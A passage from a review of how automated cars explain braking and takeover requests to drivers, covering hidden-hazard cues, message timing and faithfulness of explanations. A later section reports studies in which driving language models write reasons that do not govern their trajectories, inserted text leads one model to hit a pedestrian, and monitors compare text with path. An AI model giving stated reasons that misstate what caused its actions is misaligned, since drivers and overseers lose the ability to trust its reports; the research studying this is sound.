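Both supported groups received the same icons and an explanation of the interface, but only the group with braking turned their heads further, so instruction alone cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that slowing down gave drivers more time to look. A driver takes 4 seconds to cover the last 10 m before the corner at 9 km/h, compared with 2 seconds at 18 km/h. The intersection also had mirrors showing the side street, and these are easier to use at low speed.

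Giving drivers time to look does not show that they learned to look. To show learning, Saito and colleagues would have had to switch the system off and observe the same drivers again. Their closest measure was how much drivers moved their heads over an 800 m stretch of road, and the groups did not differ significantly at the study's strict threshold. The 85th-percentile speed on that stretch was about 2.6 km/h lower for drivers with braking than for drivers without support, which Saito and colleagues interpret as greater wariness. Part of that difference could arise because a car that spends longer at low speed produces more low readings.

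The experiment also had no group that felt the braking without seeing the icons or hearing the explanation, so it cannot show whether drivers looked around because they knew the corner was dangerous or because the car had slowed down. Adding that group, and having all drivers complete a final drive without support, would separate the effects of braking, explanation and learning.

There is some sign that automatic braking discourages drivers from learning to slow down themselves. Among younger drivers, 14 of 18 pressed the brake without any support and 14 of 18 did with cues only, but only 5 of 15 did when the car braked for them. With automatic braking, they looked into the side street more but left the slowing to the car. This is a problem at a blind corner that is missing from the map, where the car won't slow down for them.

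### Nobody comes

The obvious objection is that drivers will come to see nearly all of this braking as pointless. Suppose somebody darts out once in every 1,000 passes, and slowing from 30 km/h adds 3 seconds to each pass. The driver then loses 50 minutes for each time the braking matters, and sees an empty side street the other 999 times.

Whether the car should slow depends on what it could know before reaching the corner, which is the same whether or not anybody is there. Judging the braking by its outcome is therefore a mistake, though a natural one. Engineers who design cautious cars take this for granted. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs simulated scenes in which a pedestrian emerges with control scenes, and the model driver approaches both exactly the same way. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tests route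 planning at the crest of a hill, with and without a stationary vehicle beyond it. A planner that considered only visible objects could not stop in time when the vehicle was there.

This recent work is about how to slow down, and none of it explains the slowdown to the people in the car. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) studies how to warn people of danger hidden behind automated trucks, but those people are pedestrians about to cross.

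Occupants may care as much about gentle braking as about a good reason for it. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) reports a test-track study in which 41 people rode in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². At blind intersections, their comfort depended more on how hard the car braked than on whether another vehicle appeared. They generally preferred the two lower rates, both of which are stronger than the 0.8 m/s² in the Koganei example. However, passengers can be comfortable with braking they consider unnecessary, and they have less reason than drivers to resent losing control of the pedals.

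How often the car slows down also matters. *Comparison of Proactive Braking Intervention System Acceptability via Field Operation Tests* (Ito, Matsumi and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the same type of system with 146 older drivers in three Japanese cities. The 4.6 km route in Kashiwa had 12 places where the car could intervene, counting stop lines as well as blind crossings. The other two routes, 3.7 km and 6.1 km long, had six each. Drivers in Kashiwa felt significantly more interference at blind crossings than drivers in either of the other cities.

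Even so, more than half of the drivers in each city wanted the system in their own car, and most felt no anxiety about it. They saw more need for it among older drivers in general than for themselves. Ito and colleagues credit the display for the low anxiety, but every driver had it, so the trial cannot confirm this. Simulator experiments offer some support. *Information Sharing to Improve Understanding of Proactive Braking Intervention for Elderly Drivers* (Ito, Shino and Kamata, 2018) found that visual explanations improved drivers' trust and their understanding of the benefits. A follow-up with 12 older drivers, *Effectiveness of Information Sharing to Improve Elderly Drivers’ Acceptability* (2019), found that simplified pictures made early interventions significantly more acceptable.

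### When the driver sees no risk

A road test by the carmaker Renault shows how such explanations can fail. Renault gave 12 employees a system that warned of possible hazards but did not brake (Koustanaï, Langlois and Haué, 2024, *Technology for Improved Drivers’ Safety*). All 12 had said beforehand that they would be interested in a system that warned them about risks.

On a sharp bend where buildings blocked the view, a light strip and an icon warned of a possible obstacle further round. Seven of the 12 drivers did not notice the light, and nine did not notice the icon. Two who saw the light thought it was about the sharpness of the bend, and only one person thought of a hidden obstacle. At a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, the icon was clear enough, but eight drivers took it to mean a dangerous crossing without understanding what made it dangerous.

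The warning worked best when drivers signalled to pull out around a stopped bus. All ten who received the warning in this situation appreciated it, though only half thought that hidden pedestrians were a risk. The others were worried about oncoming traffic. They misattributed the warning, but this did no harm because staying behind the bus was the right response to either danger.

Koustanaï and colleagues conclude that warnings should match a risk that the driver perceives or can recognise afterwards. They suggest giving some warnings only when the car is going too fast for the place, and using existing traffic signs as icons. The Japanese system already does both. It brakes only when the car is above its target speed, and its "slow down" sign, which in Japan means going no faster than 10 km/h, closely matches what the car then does. The match is looser elsewhere, such as at one crossing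 in the three-city trial where the target speed was 30.3 km/h.

A familiar sign makes the action easy to understand but does not necessarily explain the reason for it. Renault's drivers recognised a pedestrian crossing and still wondered why it mattered. "Slow down" has the same weakness. The earlier icon does show the reason, which is the intersection's poor visibility.

Drivers can check this reason for slowing down, unlike a report of a hidden cyclist, because they can see that a wall blocks the view. The interface should therefore point to the wall rather than show an imaginary person. A picture of a pedestrian prompts the driver to look for somebody who is probably not there.

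Repetition can also help the driver work out why the car slowed. Suppose a driver at first thinks there is a 10% chance that the car always slows for this corner and a 90% chance that it brakes at random, in which case it has a 5% chance of braking at any given place. After one slowdown at the corner, the probability that the corner is the reason rises to 69%, and after a second it reaches 98%. Traffic differs from day to day, so repeated slowdowns also make the car ahead a less likely explanation. But an outdated map would produce the same pattern, and a driver could learn to accept braking at a corner where the wall came down years ago.

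No experiment has yet followed drivers long enough to show that they learn the reason this way. In the three-city trial, participants used the system on three drives, at most about a week apart. Someone who passes the same corner every day for a year might start slowing down unprompted, or might just get tired of the car doing it.

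## Stating the reason in words, during and after the event

A driver who passes the same blind corner every day may eventually work out why the car slows there, but a spoken sentence could give the reason the first time. It could also mention a hazard that repeated trips would not reveal, such as a cyclist hidden behind a van one morning.

The car can announce its action ("The car is braking"), give the cause ("Hidden cyclist") or instruct the driver ("Stay off the accelerator"). Researchers call the first a "how" message and the second a "why" message.

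The announcement does little to prevent misattribution, because its words fit every possible cause equally well. In the earlier street example, the driver would still consider the car ahead the most likely cause, at 58%. Stating the cause can change that probability, whereas an instruction may produce the right behaviour without changing what the driver believes.

### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

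Koo and colleagues used a driving simulator at Stanford University to compare telling drivers what a car was about to do with telling them why. Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12 km course in a car that braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

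Drivers who heard only the announcement ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the announcement and the cause. Without the announcement, hearing the cause made no difference to this measure. Drivers felt best with the cause alone and worst with the combined message, even though it was the safest. Koo and colleagues think it gave drivers too much to process at once. They recommend giving both when safety is critical, and the cause alone otherwise.

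The safety result is weaker than it looks, because only one of six driving measures, running over the road edge, showed a significant effect. Collisions did not. Testing each measure for the effect of the announcement, the cause and their combination makes 18 tests. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 17% chance of at least one reaching the 1% level by luck. Running over the edge is also a steering failure. The main worry with a hidden hazard is that the driver will cancel the braking, and the experiment did not measure that.

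"Obstacle ahead" was clear in the simulator because the debris or the jaywalker was in plain view, but it would cause more trouble on a real street. If the car brakes for a cyclist behind a van and there is another car in front, a driver who hears the message will naturally think of the car in front. The message would then strengthen the wrong belief, as "left" did in the street example, so the best wording depends on what else the driver can see.

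In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied stronger interventions. They showed text messages to 46 people in a simulator after the car had blocked their control or taken it away. Messages that gave the reason for the intervention improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than messages about who had control. However, drivers' opinions of the intervention itself depended mainly on the situation and only slightly on the text. Drivers also looked at the display more often when the car took control away than when it blocked them, perhaps because they were looking for an explanation.

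### Telling the driver what to do

An instruction saves the driver from working out a response, but it may not save much time. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had people watch videos from a driver's viewpoint and press keys to change lane or speed. Some cues specified which of the two tasks was coming, and others signalled only that there would be one. People responded in 585 milliseconds after a specific cue and 628 after a general one. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.6 m in the 43 milliseconds saved.

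The advantage shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds when an unrelated word puzzle interrupted the task, as a phone call might. Participants made errors in only about 1% of trials, so the experiment could hardly show whether instructions prevent wrong actions, which is probably their main benefit on the road.

Adding an instruction to a stated cause can make a message less effective. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an automated car handed control back to young drivers. The message "crosswalk ahead" seemed to help them avoid crashes more than "take over control" or the longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". "Crosswalk ahead" names a feature of the road that drivers can find at once, and most drivers know what to look for there.

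During automatic braking, the driver should usually leave the pedals alone. "Hidden cyclist" takes less time to say than "Stay off the accelerator", and it gives a driver who thinks the car has made a mistake a reason not to override the braking, so no instruction is needed. When the car asks the driver to intervene, however, "take over" is the essential part of the message, because the driver has to act whatever the cause.

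### Fog and a curve at the same time

Adding information to a takeover request does not necessarily improve the driver's awareness of the situation. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of adding information in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher ratings when they had the extra information, but abstract information did not improve their measured situation awareness.

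Matsuo and colleagues tested concrete information in scenes with more than one plausible trigger. Their simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h but could not handle curves with a radius below 230 m or fog that reduced visibility to less than 40 m. Ten seconds before reaching either limit, it asked the driver to take over.

The 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, first read a manual that gave both limits among several others. They then went through nine scenes that each combined fog with a curve:

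- In three scenes, the fog was thin and the curve was sharp, so the curve triggered the request.
- In three, the fog was thick and the curve was slight, so the fog triggered it.
- In three, both were mild and no request came.

A driver could not learn the rule just by noticing fog or a curve, because both were always there. Four more scenes had only a curve or only fog.

The three groups of 15 drivers heard different messages. One heard only "Take over!", repeated once. Another also heard the trigger, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The last group heard the same request with the trigger, and five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on, a voice explained the reason. It said that the system had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles either in fog when visibility was 40 m or less, or in a curve with a radius below 230 m. There were eight requests in all, so these drivers heard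 each reason four times.

In the final scene, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather and the request failed. The automation switched off at the limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, drivers took a test on whether the system could drive in each of the 13 earlier scenes.

| Result | Request only | Trigger named | Trigger named, reason given later |
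|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

All three differences in test scores were statistically significant. Drivers' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly, but a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 15.

Naming the trigger improved the scores but barely changed what drivers did when the request failed to come, probably because "Sharp curve" identifies the feature that mattered this time but not how sharp a curve has to be. The later explanation gave the limit in metres, and road signs in the simulator showed the radius of each curve, so a driver who remembered the 230-metre limit could predict a request and notice when none came.

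### How much the experiment proves

The evidence is stronger for earlier takeovers than for fewer collisions. Of the two groups that heard the trigger, one had 5 early takeovers and 6 collisions, and the other had 12 early takeovers and 1 collision. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 0.03 for early takeovers and about 0.08 for collisions.

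The test scores probably overstate how much the explanations helped. The questions gave visibility and curve radius in metres, and the drivers who heard the reasons had heard the two relevant limits repeatedly, so some of their advantage may just come from remembering two numbers. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 8, just one point below the median of the group that heard only the request. That group had read the same limits in the manual, so its low score suggests that reading about a limit once does not teach drivers to apply it.

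Matsuo and colleagues did not report how quickly drivers responded to the requests that worked, so the experiment does not show whether naming the trigger reduces the hesitation they were worried about. They also had no group that heard the later reason without the trigger cue, so the reason alone might have worked just as well.

This experiment differs in larger ways from a car that brakes for a hidden cyclist. The drivers were young, had no other task, and had ten seconds to take over. They could also see both the fog and the curve, so the cue only had to direct them to one of the two, whereas the cyclist is out of sight.

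The driver should also learn something different. A curve that is too sharp will still be there tomorrow, but the cyclist will be gone, so the lasting lesson is that the car can receive reports of bicycles that are out of sight.

### A few words now and the reason later

The lengths of the messages show why it makes sense to split them. In Japanese, the language of the experiment, the bare request took two seconds and the version naming the trigger took four, both including a repetition. The full reason took ten seconds, as long as the entire warning period, and at 80 km/h the car would have travelled 222 m in that time.

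So the trigger cue should come when the driver has to respond to the present event. The reason explanation, which is for the next event, should come when the driver has attention to spare.

An earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues seems to count against giving reasons later. They explained each takeover request 14 seconds after making it. Matsuo and colleagues report that, over repeated takeovers, the explanations did not affect trust or acceptance, although drivers felt they understood the system better. Körber and colleagues did not check whether that understanding was correct, and their explanations covered the cause and effect of each request but not the limits of the system.

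Timing may have contributed. Matsuo and colleagues cite research finding that drivers can take about 10 seconds to respond to a request and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control, so an explanation after 14 seconds may reach a driver who is still busy. In the fog experiment, drivers switched the automation back on an average of 35 seconds after taking over, and heard the reason five seconds later.

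Trust is also a poor measure of whether such an explanation has worked. In Körber and colleagues' experiment, drivers who received explanations trusted the car less after a takeover caused by roadworks, which may be a sensible reaction to learning that the car cannot cope with them. Matsuo and colleagues measured knowledge and behaviour, not trust, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. An explanation of why the car braked for a hidden cyclist might well raise trust, since the driver learns of something the car can do, but neither experiment tested this.

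In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed that their trust in an automated car would improve significantly if it could explain its actions, and 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand it. These answers are good evidence that people want explanations, but weak evidence that explanations will change how much they trust the car.

Explaining an intervention afterwards is still useful in practice. One Tesla driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described a car that braked from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear motorway and was nearly hit from behind. The driver checked the car's reports, found nothing about the event, and did not use the system for about a month. A record might not have restored the driver's confidence, especially if the braking was a mistake, but it would have given the driver more than guesswork for deciding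 whether to keep using the system.

An explanation given after the event cannot replace the cue. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred to get an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. The review also reports that people want explanations mainly in risky situations, not as a continuous commentary.

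### When the car should keep quiet

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested the drawbacks of continuous commentary. They put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. On some rides, a voice described every event immediately. On others, the researchers had decided in advance whether each message would come immediately, 20 seconds later or not at all, depending on its importance and what the passenger was doing.

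| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Every message immediately | Selected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the communication decision | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The loss of usefulness came from the messages the car withheld. Passengers found delayed messages about as useful as immediate ones, and thought their timing more appropriate. This supports giving the reason later, though the delayed messages concerned a blocked drop-off point and a later arrival time, not an emergency.

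The results for withheld messages are more relevant to hidden hazards. When a pedestrian crossed in full view of a passenger watching the road, the usefulness score was 4.71 with a message and 2.39 without one. Some passengers were happy with the silence because they could see what was happening. Others wanted confirmation, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A driver who cannot see the hazard has a much stronger reason to want that confirmation.

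Passengers who trusted automated cars more before the experiment responded more favourably to selected timing. A car could therefore let its driver choose how much to hear, as long as the trigger cue for a hidden hazard stays on.

Language models can now compose explanations during a drive, which worsens the problem of too much explanation. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a road demonstration in which a model planned a route through traffic and a synthetic voice read out its reasoning. The researchers found that frequent reasoning and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. They used simple icons for detected road users and planned actions. They advise against repeating an explanation throughout a long manoeuvre and warn that a late explanation may be less useful. A model that must finish a sentence before the car can speak it is suited to explaining the reason, but the trigger cue needs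 to come straight from the system that detected the hazard.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to decide when the car should explain its actions. The car explains itself only when, for a clear safety reason, it acts against the passenger's request, such as by slowing down after the passenger has asked to go faster. For hidden hazards, a better rule would be to explain when the car's action conflicts with what the driver can see. A car that knows the positions of the van and the cyclist could estimate whether the van blocks the driver's view of the cyclist, and add the word "hidden" only when it does.

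The cue itself does not need a language model. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), people's explanations of driving draw on a limited set of reusable grammatical patterns. A designer could write a few fixed phrases with a slot for the type of road user and test every one before the car goes on sale. That would reduce the chance of a wrong explanation. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found, with 232 participants, that wrong explanations can lower people's opinion of a car's driving even when the driving is identical.

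### Showing what the car intends to do

A display can also distinguish action from cause without words. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. One windscreen display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, which is close to a "why" message. Another drew the path the car planned to take, which is close to a "how" message. A third showed both, and a fourth group of drivers had no display.

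In each of six events, the car missed a hazard or planned a path that conflicted with one, and it gave no warning. Drivers had to notice the problem by watching the road or the display, where a pedestrian might, for example, have no box.

Drivers' rated situation awareness was higher with boxes alone than with no display or with boxes and a path together. The path increased trust by 15.5 points on its own and by 20.8 points with boxes, on a scale where the average was 46. But the car kept failing, so the extra trust was not obviously a benefit. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, though those with better situation awareness succeeded more often.

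In half of the events, the hazard was hidden at first, for example behind a parked vehicle, and drivers took over about a second later than when it was visible from the start. A planned path that ends before the crossing would show a driver that the car is about to stop, but would not correct a mistaken belief that it is stopping for the car ahead.

### What to say about the hidden cyclist

In the opening example, the partial braking starts 1.9 seconds before the paths would meet, and the cyclist comes into view about 0.7 seconds later. A two-word cue takes roughly a second to speak, so if it began with the braking, the cyclist would be visible before it ended.

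The cue should therefore start about a second before the brakes, as it did in Koo and colleagues' experiment. The following sequence does this. Its times assume that neither the car nor the cyclist has slowed down.

| Time before the paths meet | Event | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s | Car predicts a collision from the radio report | "Hidden cyclist", from the right-hand speaker, with an icon of a bicycle behind a van |
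| 1.9 s | Partial braking starts | Icon stays on, with no new words |
| About 1.2 s | Cyclist comes into view | Icon changes to a bicycle without the van |
| After the car stops | Cyclist passes | Icon stays on until the cyclist has gone |
| Later, when the driver is parked or driving steadily | Driver has time to listen | "The car braked for a cyclist behind the van. The bicycle sent its position by radio. The car cannot detect hidden bicycles that have no transmitter." |
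| After the journey | Driver checks the record | Time, place, trigger and what the car did |

Playing the voice from the right gives the direction without adding a word. "Hidden" is worth the extra time because a driver who hears only "cyclist" might think it refers to a different cyclist in plain view. The sequence leaves out "The car is braking" and any instruction because they would delay the information that the driver cannot work out alone. If the driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking, the car could repeat "Hidden cyclist" once, since a mistaken belief is most dangerous then.

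An early warning may prove unnecessary. At 2.9 seconds, a cyclist doing 15 km/h is still 12 m from the crossing point and may stop, so the driver would hear a warning with no braking after it. That is a nuisance, but much less harmful than braking unnecessarily.

The last sentence of the later explanation serves the same purpose as the limits of 40 m and 230 m in the fog experiment. Without it, a driver might conclude that the car can detect every cyclist behind every van. Hearing the whole explanation each time would soon become tiresome, so the car could play it for the first few events and after that only keep it in the record. Four repetitions of each reason were enough to make a difference in the fog experiment, but nobody has tested how many a driver needs in ordinary use or how long the effect lasts.

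The later explanation matters most if the cyclist turns off before the crossing, because the driver feels the car brake, looks to the right and sees only a van. If the car has received a report that the bicycle turned away, the explanation should include it, since the driver has no other way to find out why no bicycle appeared.

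## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Telling the driver that the car braked for a hidden cyclist helps only if the cyclist was the reason. The software that composes the message is often separate from the software that decides to brake, so a car can brake for one object and name another. A driver who hears "pedestrian" will notice the mistake if the cyclist is in view, but not if a van hides the cyclist.

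### From the sensor to the message

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides an automated car's work into perception, localisation, planning, control and system management, which includes the displays and the event recorder. The message to the operator comes last, so an error at any earlier step can affect it.

| Step | At the crossing | How the message can go wrong |
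|---|---|---|
| Raw detection | The radio receives a position report | A stray reflection looks like an object |
| Fused track | Software merges reports that seem to come from one object | It merges the cyclist with a pedestrian at the kerb |
| Object class | Software labels the track "cyclist" | The track has no label yet, so the display guesses |
| Predicted path | The cyclist will reach the car's lane in two seconds | Two objects will reach the lane, and the display shows one |
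| Decision to act | The planner applies the brakes | The planner reacts to an object that the display never receives |
| Display | An icon of a bicycle appears | A separate program works out a reason afterwards |

A car needs only an object's position and speed to predict a collision, so it may start braking before it has identified the object. If the display has to show a pedestrian or a bicycle at that moment, it may show the wrong one.

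The display can also draw on a part of the system that had no role in the braking. Suppose the boxes on the windscreen come from the forward camera, while the brakes respond to a radio report of a cyclist. The driver then sees a box around the car ahead but none around the cyclist. The box marks the car accurately, but it wrongly suggests that the car caused the braking.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system in which a separate program explained the actions of a simulated car. The program used a decision tree trained on recorded driving to predict what the car would do. If the prediction was right, the program based its explanation on the steps the tree had followed. If not, it used fixed rules. An explanation taken from the tree shows why the tree predicted the action, which is not necessarily why the car took it.

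If a language model writes an explanation after the drive using the camera video but not the planner's record, it has to infer the cause from the visible scene, as the driver does. It may well identify the car ahead as the cause too.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, note that ordinary people can often spot a wrong explanation of driving, whereas detecting a wrong medical diagnosis takes an expert. People lose this advantage when they cannot see the hazard. The paper also cites a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

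### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it names what changed the machine's action, and plausible if people find it convincing. "Slowing for the car ahead" is plausible almost whenever a car brakes in traffic, but it is unfaithful if the car would have braked just as hard with no car in front.

The counterfactual test checks this directly. It removes an object from the machine's input, leaves everything else the same, and runs the decision again. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a set of test questions about cause and effect in driving, define an object X as an active cause if

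S(G) ≠ S(G without X)

G is the scene over the last two seconds, and S is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. Active causes are separated from objects that could soon become causes, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and from objects that are merely visible, such as a parked car on the far side.

Suppose a car calculates how hard it would have to brake for each object, and brakes at the highest value if that is above 2 m/s². The hidden cyclist requires 4 m/s², the car ahead 1 m/s² and the pedestrian at the kerb none. The table's middle column shows the test in this case. In the right-hand column, the car ahead has slowed sharply and also requires 4 m/s².

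| Removed from the input | Braking when only the cyclist requires it | Braking when the car ahead requires it too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Pedestrian | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Car ahead | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Hidden cyclist | None | 4 m/s² |
| Car ahead and hidden cyclist | None | None |

In the middle column, the braking stops only when the cyclist is removed, so the test identifies the cyclist as the cause. In the right-hand column, either the cyclist or the car ahead would have been enough to cause the braking. Removing any single object therefore changes nothing, and the test wrongly suggests that the car braked for no reason.

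Removing objects in pairs solves this, but with ten objects there are 45 pairs to test as well as the ten single objects. Measuring how hard the car brakes, and not just whether it does, also helps when the two objects require different amounts of braking. If the car ahead required only 3 m/s², removing the cyclist would reduce the braking from 4 to 3 m/s².

Sometimes two objects are both necessary for an intervention. A car might brake for a cyclist only because an oncoming lorry prevents it from steering around the cyclist. Without either one, the car would not brake, so the test correctly identifies both, and a message that mentions only the cyclist is true but incomplete.

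When either object alone would have triggered the intervention, the message should name the one the driver cannot see, because the driver can find the other without help.

A faithful explanation can still be false about the world. In the earlier case, where the car mistakes a reflection for a cyclist, the explanation "hidden cyclist" passes the test because removing the reflection stops the braking.

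### Driving models that write their reasons

The removal test is easy to run on a planner that keeps a list of objects, but much harder to run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write some reasoning and output a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. If such a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian and plans a path that slows down, the stated reason may still not be why it planned that path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not depend on the text. A model with this design can write that it will yield while outputting a trajectory that does not yield.

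In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose trajectories take their reasoning into account. They changed the meaning of each model's reasoning text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much more this moved the planned path than a harmless paraphrase did. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

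The models AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to whether there was any text. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far as blanking the cameras did, while changing its meaning moved the path only about 3% as far. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but only 14% to 19% as much as to blanked cameras.

The researchers then applied the removal test to three of the models. They edited the camera images to erase an object that the model had given as a reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections. The new text never cited the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text.

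They also checked whether each model drove in the direction its text stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its text, because it uses only the side on which the path ends. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around a truck can still end up on the right. AutoVLA's text usually matched its direction even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path, so a match is poor evidence that the text is the reason for the path.

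Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, showed this even more clearly in a simulator. ORION's text agreed with its speed control more often than the text of either Alpamayo model they tested did with its own. They then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The passage shortened the planned path at 82% of steps. The same words shuffled into nonsense had the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect.

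Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to what the inserted text meant. When the researchers inserted text about a stopped car that was not there, it travelled 20 m less than usual in about six seconds. When they inserted text stating that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without that text. The same text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane.

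Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning, but the effects they found were weak, so the two teams differ mainly on how much it responds. Nguyen and colleagues regard their own figures as upper limits because the simulator's images were unlike those in Alpamayo's training, which probably made the model depend more on the text.

The pedestrian result also shows a drawback of faithful reasoning. If the text controls the car, an error in the text can cause a crash. The text had the most influence when the obstacle was least conspicuous, so it might have even more when the cameras cannot detect the hazard at all, though none of these experiments tested that.

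### Checking the text against the path

A car could compare the text with its planned trajectory before showing the text to anyone. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a monitor that does this, tested on 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators found 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

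A mismatch between the stated reason and the vehicle's path is a useful danger sign, although the monitor also raised many false alarms. The monitor cannot detect a stated reason that fits the path but gives the wrong cause, because "slowing for the car ahead" matches any path that slows down, including one that slows for a hidden cyclist.

The models may share the driver's bias towards conspicuous objects. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects influenced the car. The ten driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate about objects that did influence it than about irrelevant ones, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to treat whatever stands out as a cause. The three general-purpose models tended to be more accurate about the irrelevant objects. A model's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how accurately it predicted the car's path.

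Training can improve the match between text and path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a second model to detect inconsistencies and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On driving scenes from Germany, the driving model's text and path were consistent with each other and with the scene in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The AI system Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the measure is somewhat biased towards the method.

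They also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6%. Both models nearly always failed, and the difference between them is about two scenes. In one scene, a model rewarded only for its path wrote that it should slow down, but it sped up.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still choose its action in some other way. *Commit2Drive* (2026) adds that most methods only encourage agreement between text and action, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside these models. This is another reason not to let a language model decide what caused the braking. It can instead turn the planner's record of which object required the braking into a sentence afterward.

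### What wrong explanations do to people

Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car. Each person watched nine scenes three times each, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. In one scene the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also got the action wrong, describing it as merging right.

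| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All these differences were statistically significant. The loss of confidence in the driving is reasonable, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make other mistakes. Messages that got the action wrong lowered confidence more when the manoeuvre they described would have caused a crash.

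Watching the same scene three times made the errors easy to spot, so the effect may be smaller on the road. But when the hazard is hidden, a driver who cannot detect the error has no reason to lose confidence and may instead rely completely on a wrong explanation.

A designer might keep messages vague to avoid errors. Omeiza and colleagues compared vague and specific messages with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Vague messages concealed the car's recognition errors, while specific messages revealed even harmless errors, such as calling a van a bus. Being specific had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt. But passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific messages revealed many errors instead of a few.

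A vague message such as "Obstacle ahead" works poorly for a hidden hazard, because the driver will think it refers to the car in front. The message should be as specific as the system's information allows, without going beyond it.

### Letting drivers watch the recognition system

Another approach is to continuously show drivers what the car recognises, so that they learn its limits before an emergency. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulator with 18 drivers aged 20 to 25. The car steered and kept its distance by itself. For one group, a head-up display drew a box around every object that an image-recognition program detected. The program recognised cars, buses and trucks, but not motorcycles or traffic pylons.

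The drivers passed harmless examples of these gaps, such as a motorcycle in the next lane with no box around it. Near the end of each drive they faced a real danger, either a car pulling out in front of them or pylons in their lane, and had to intervene.

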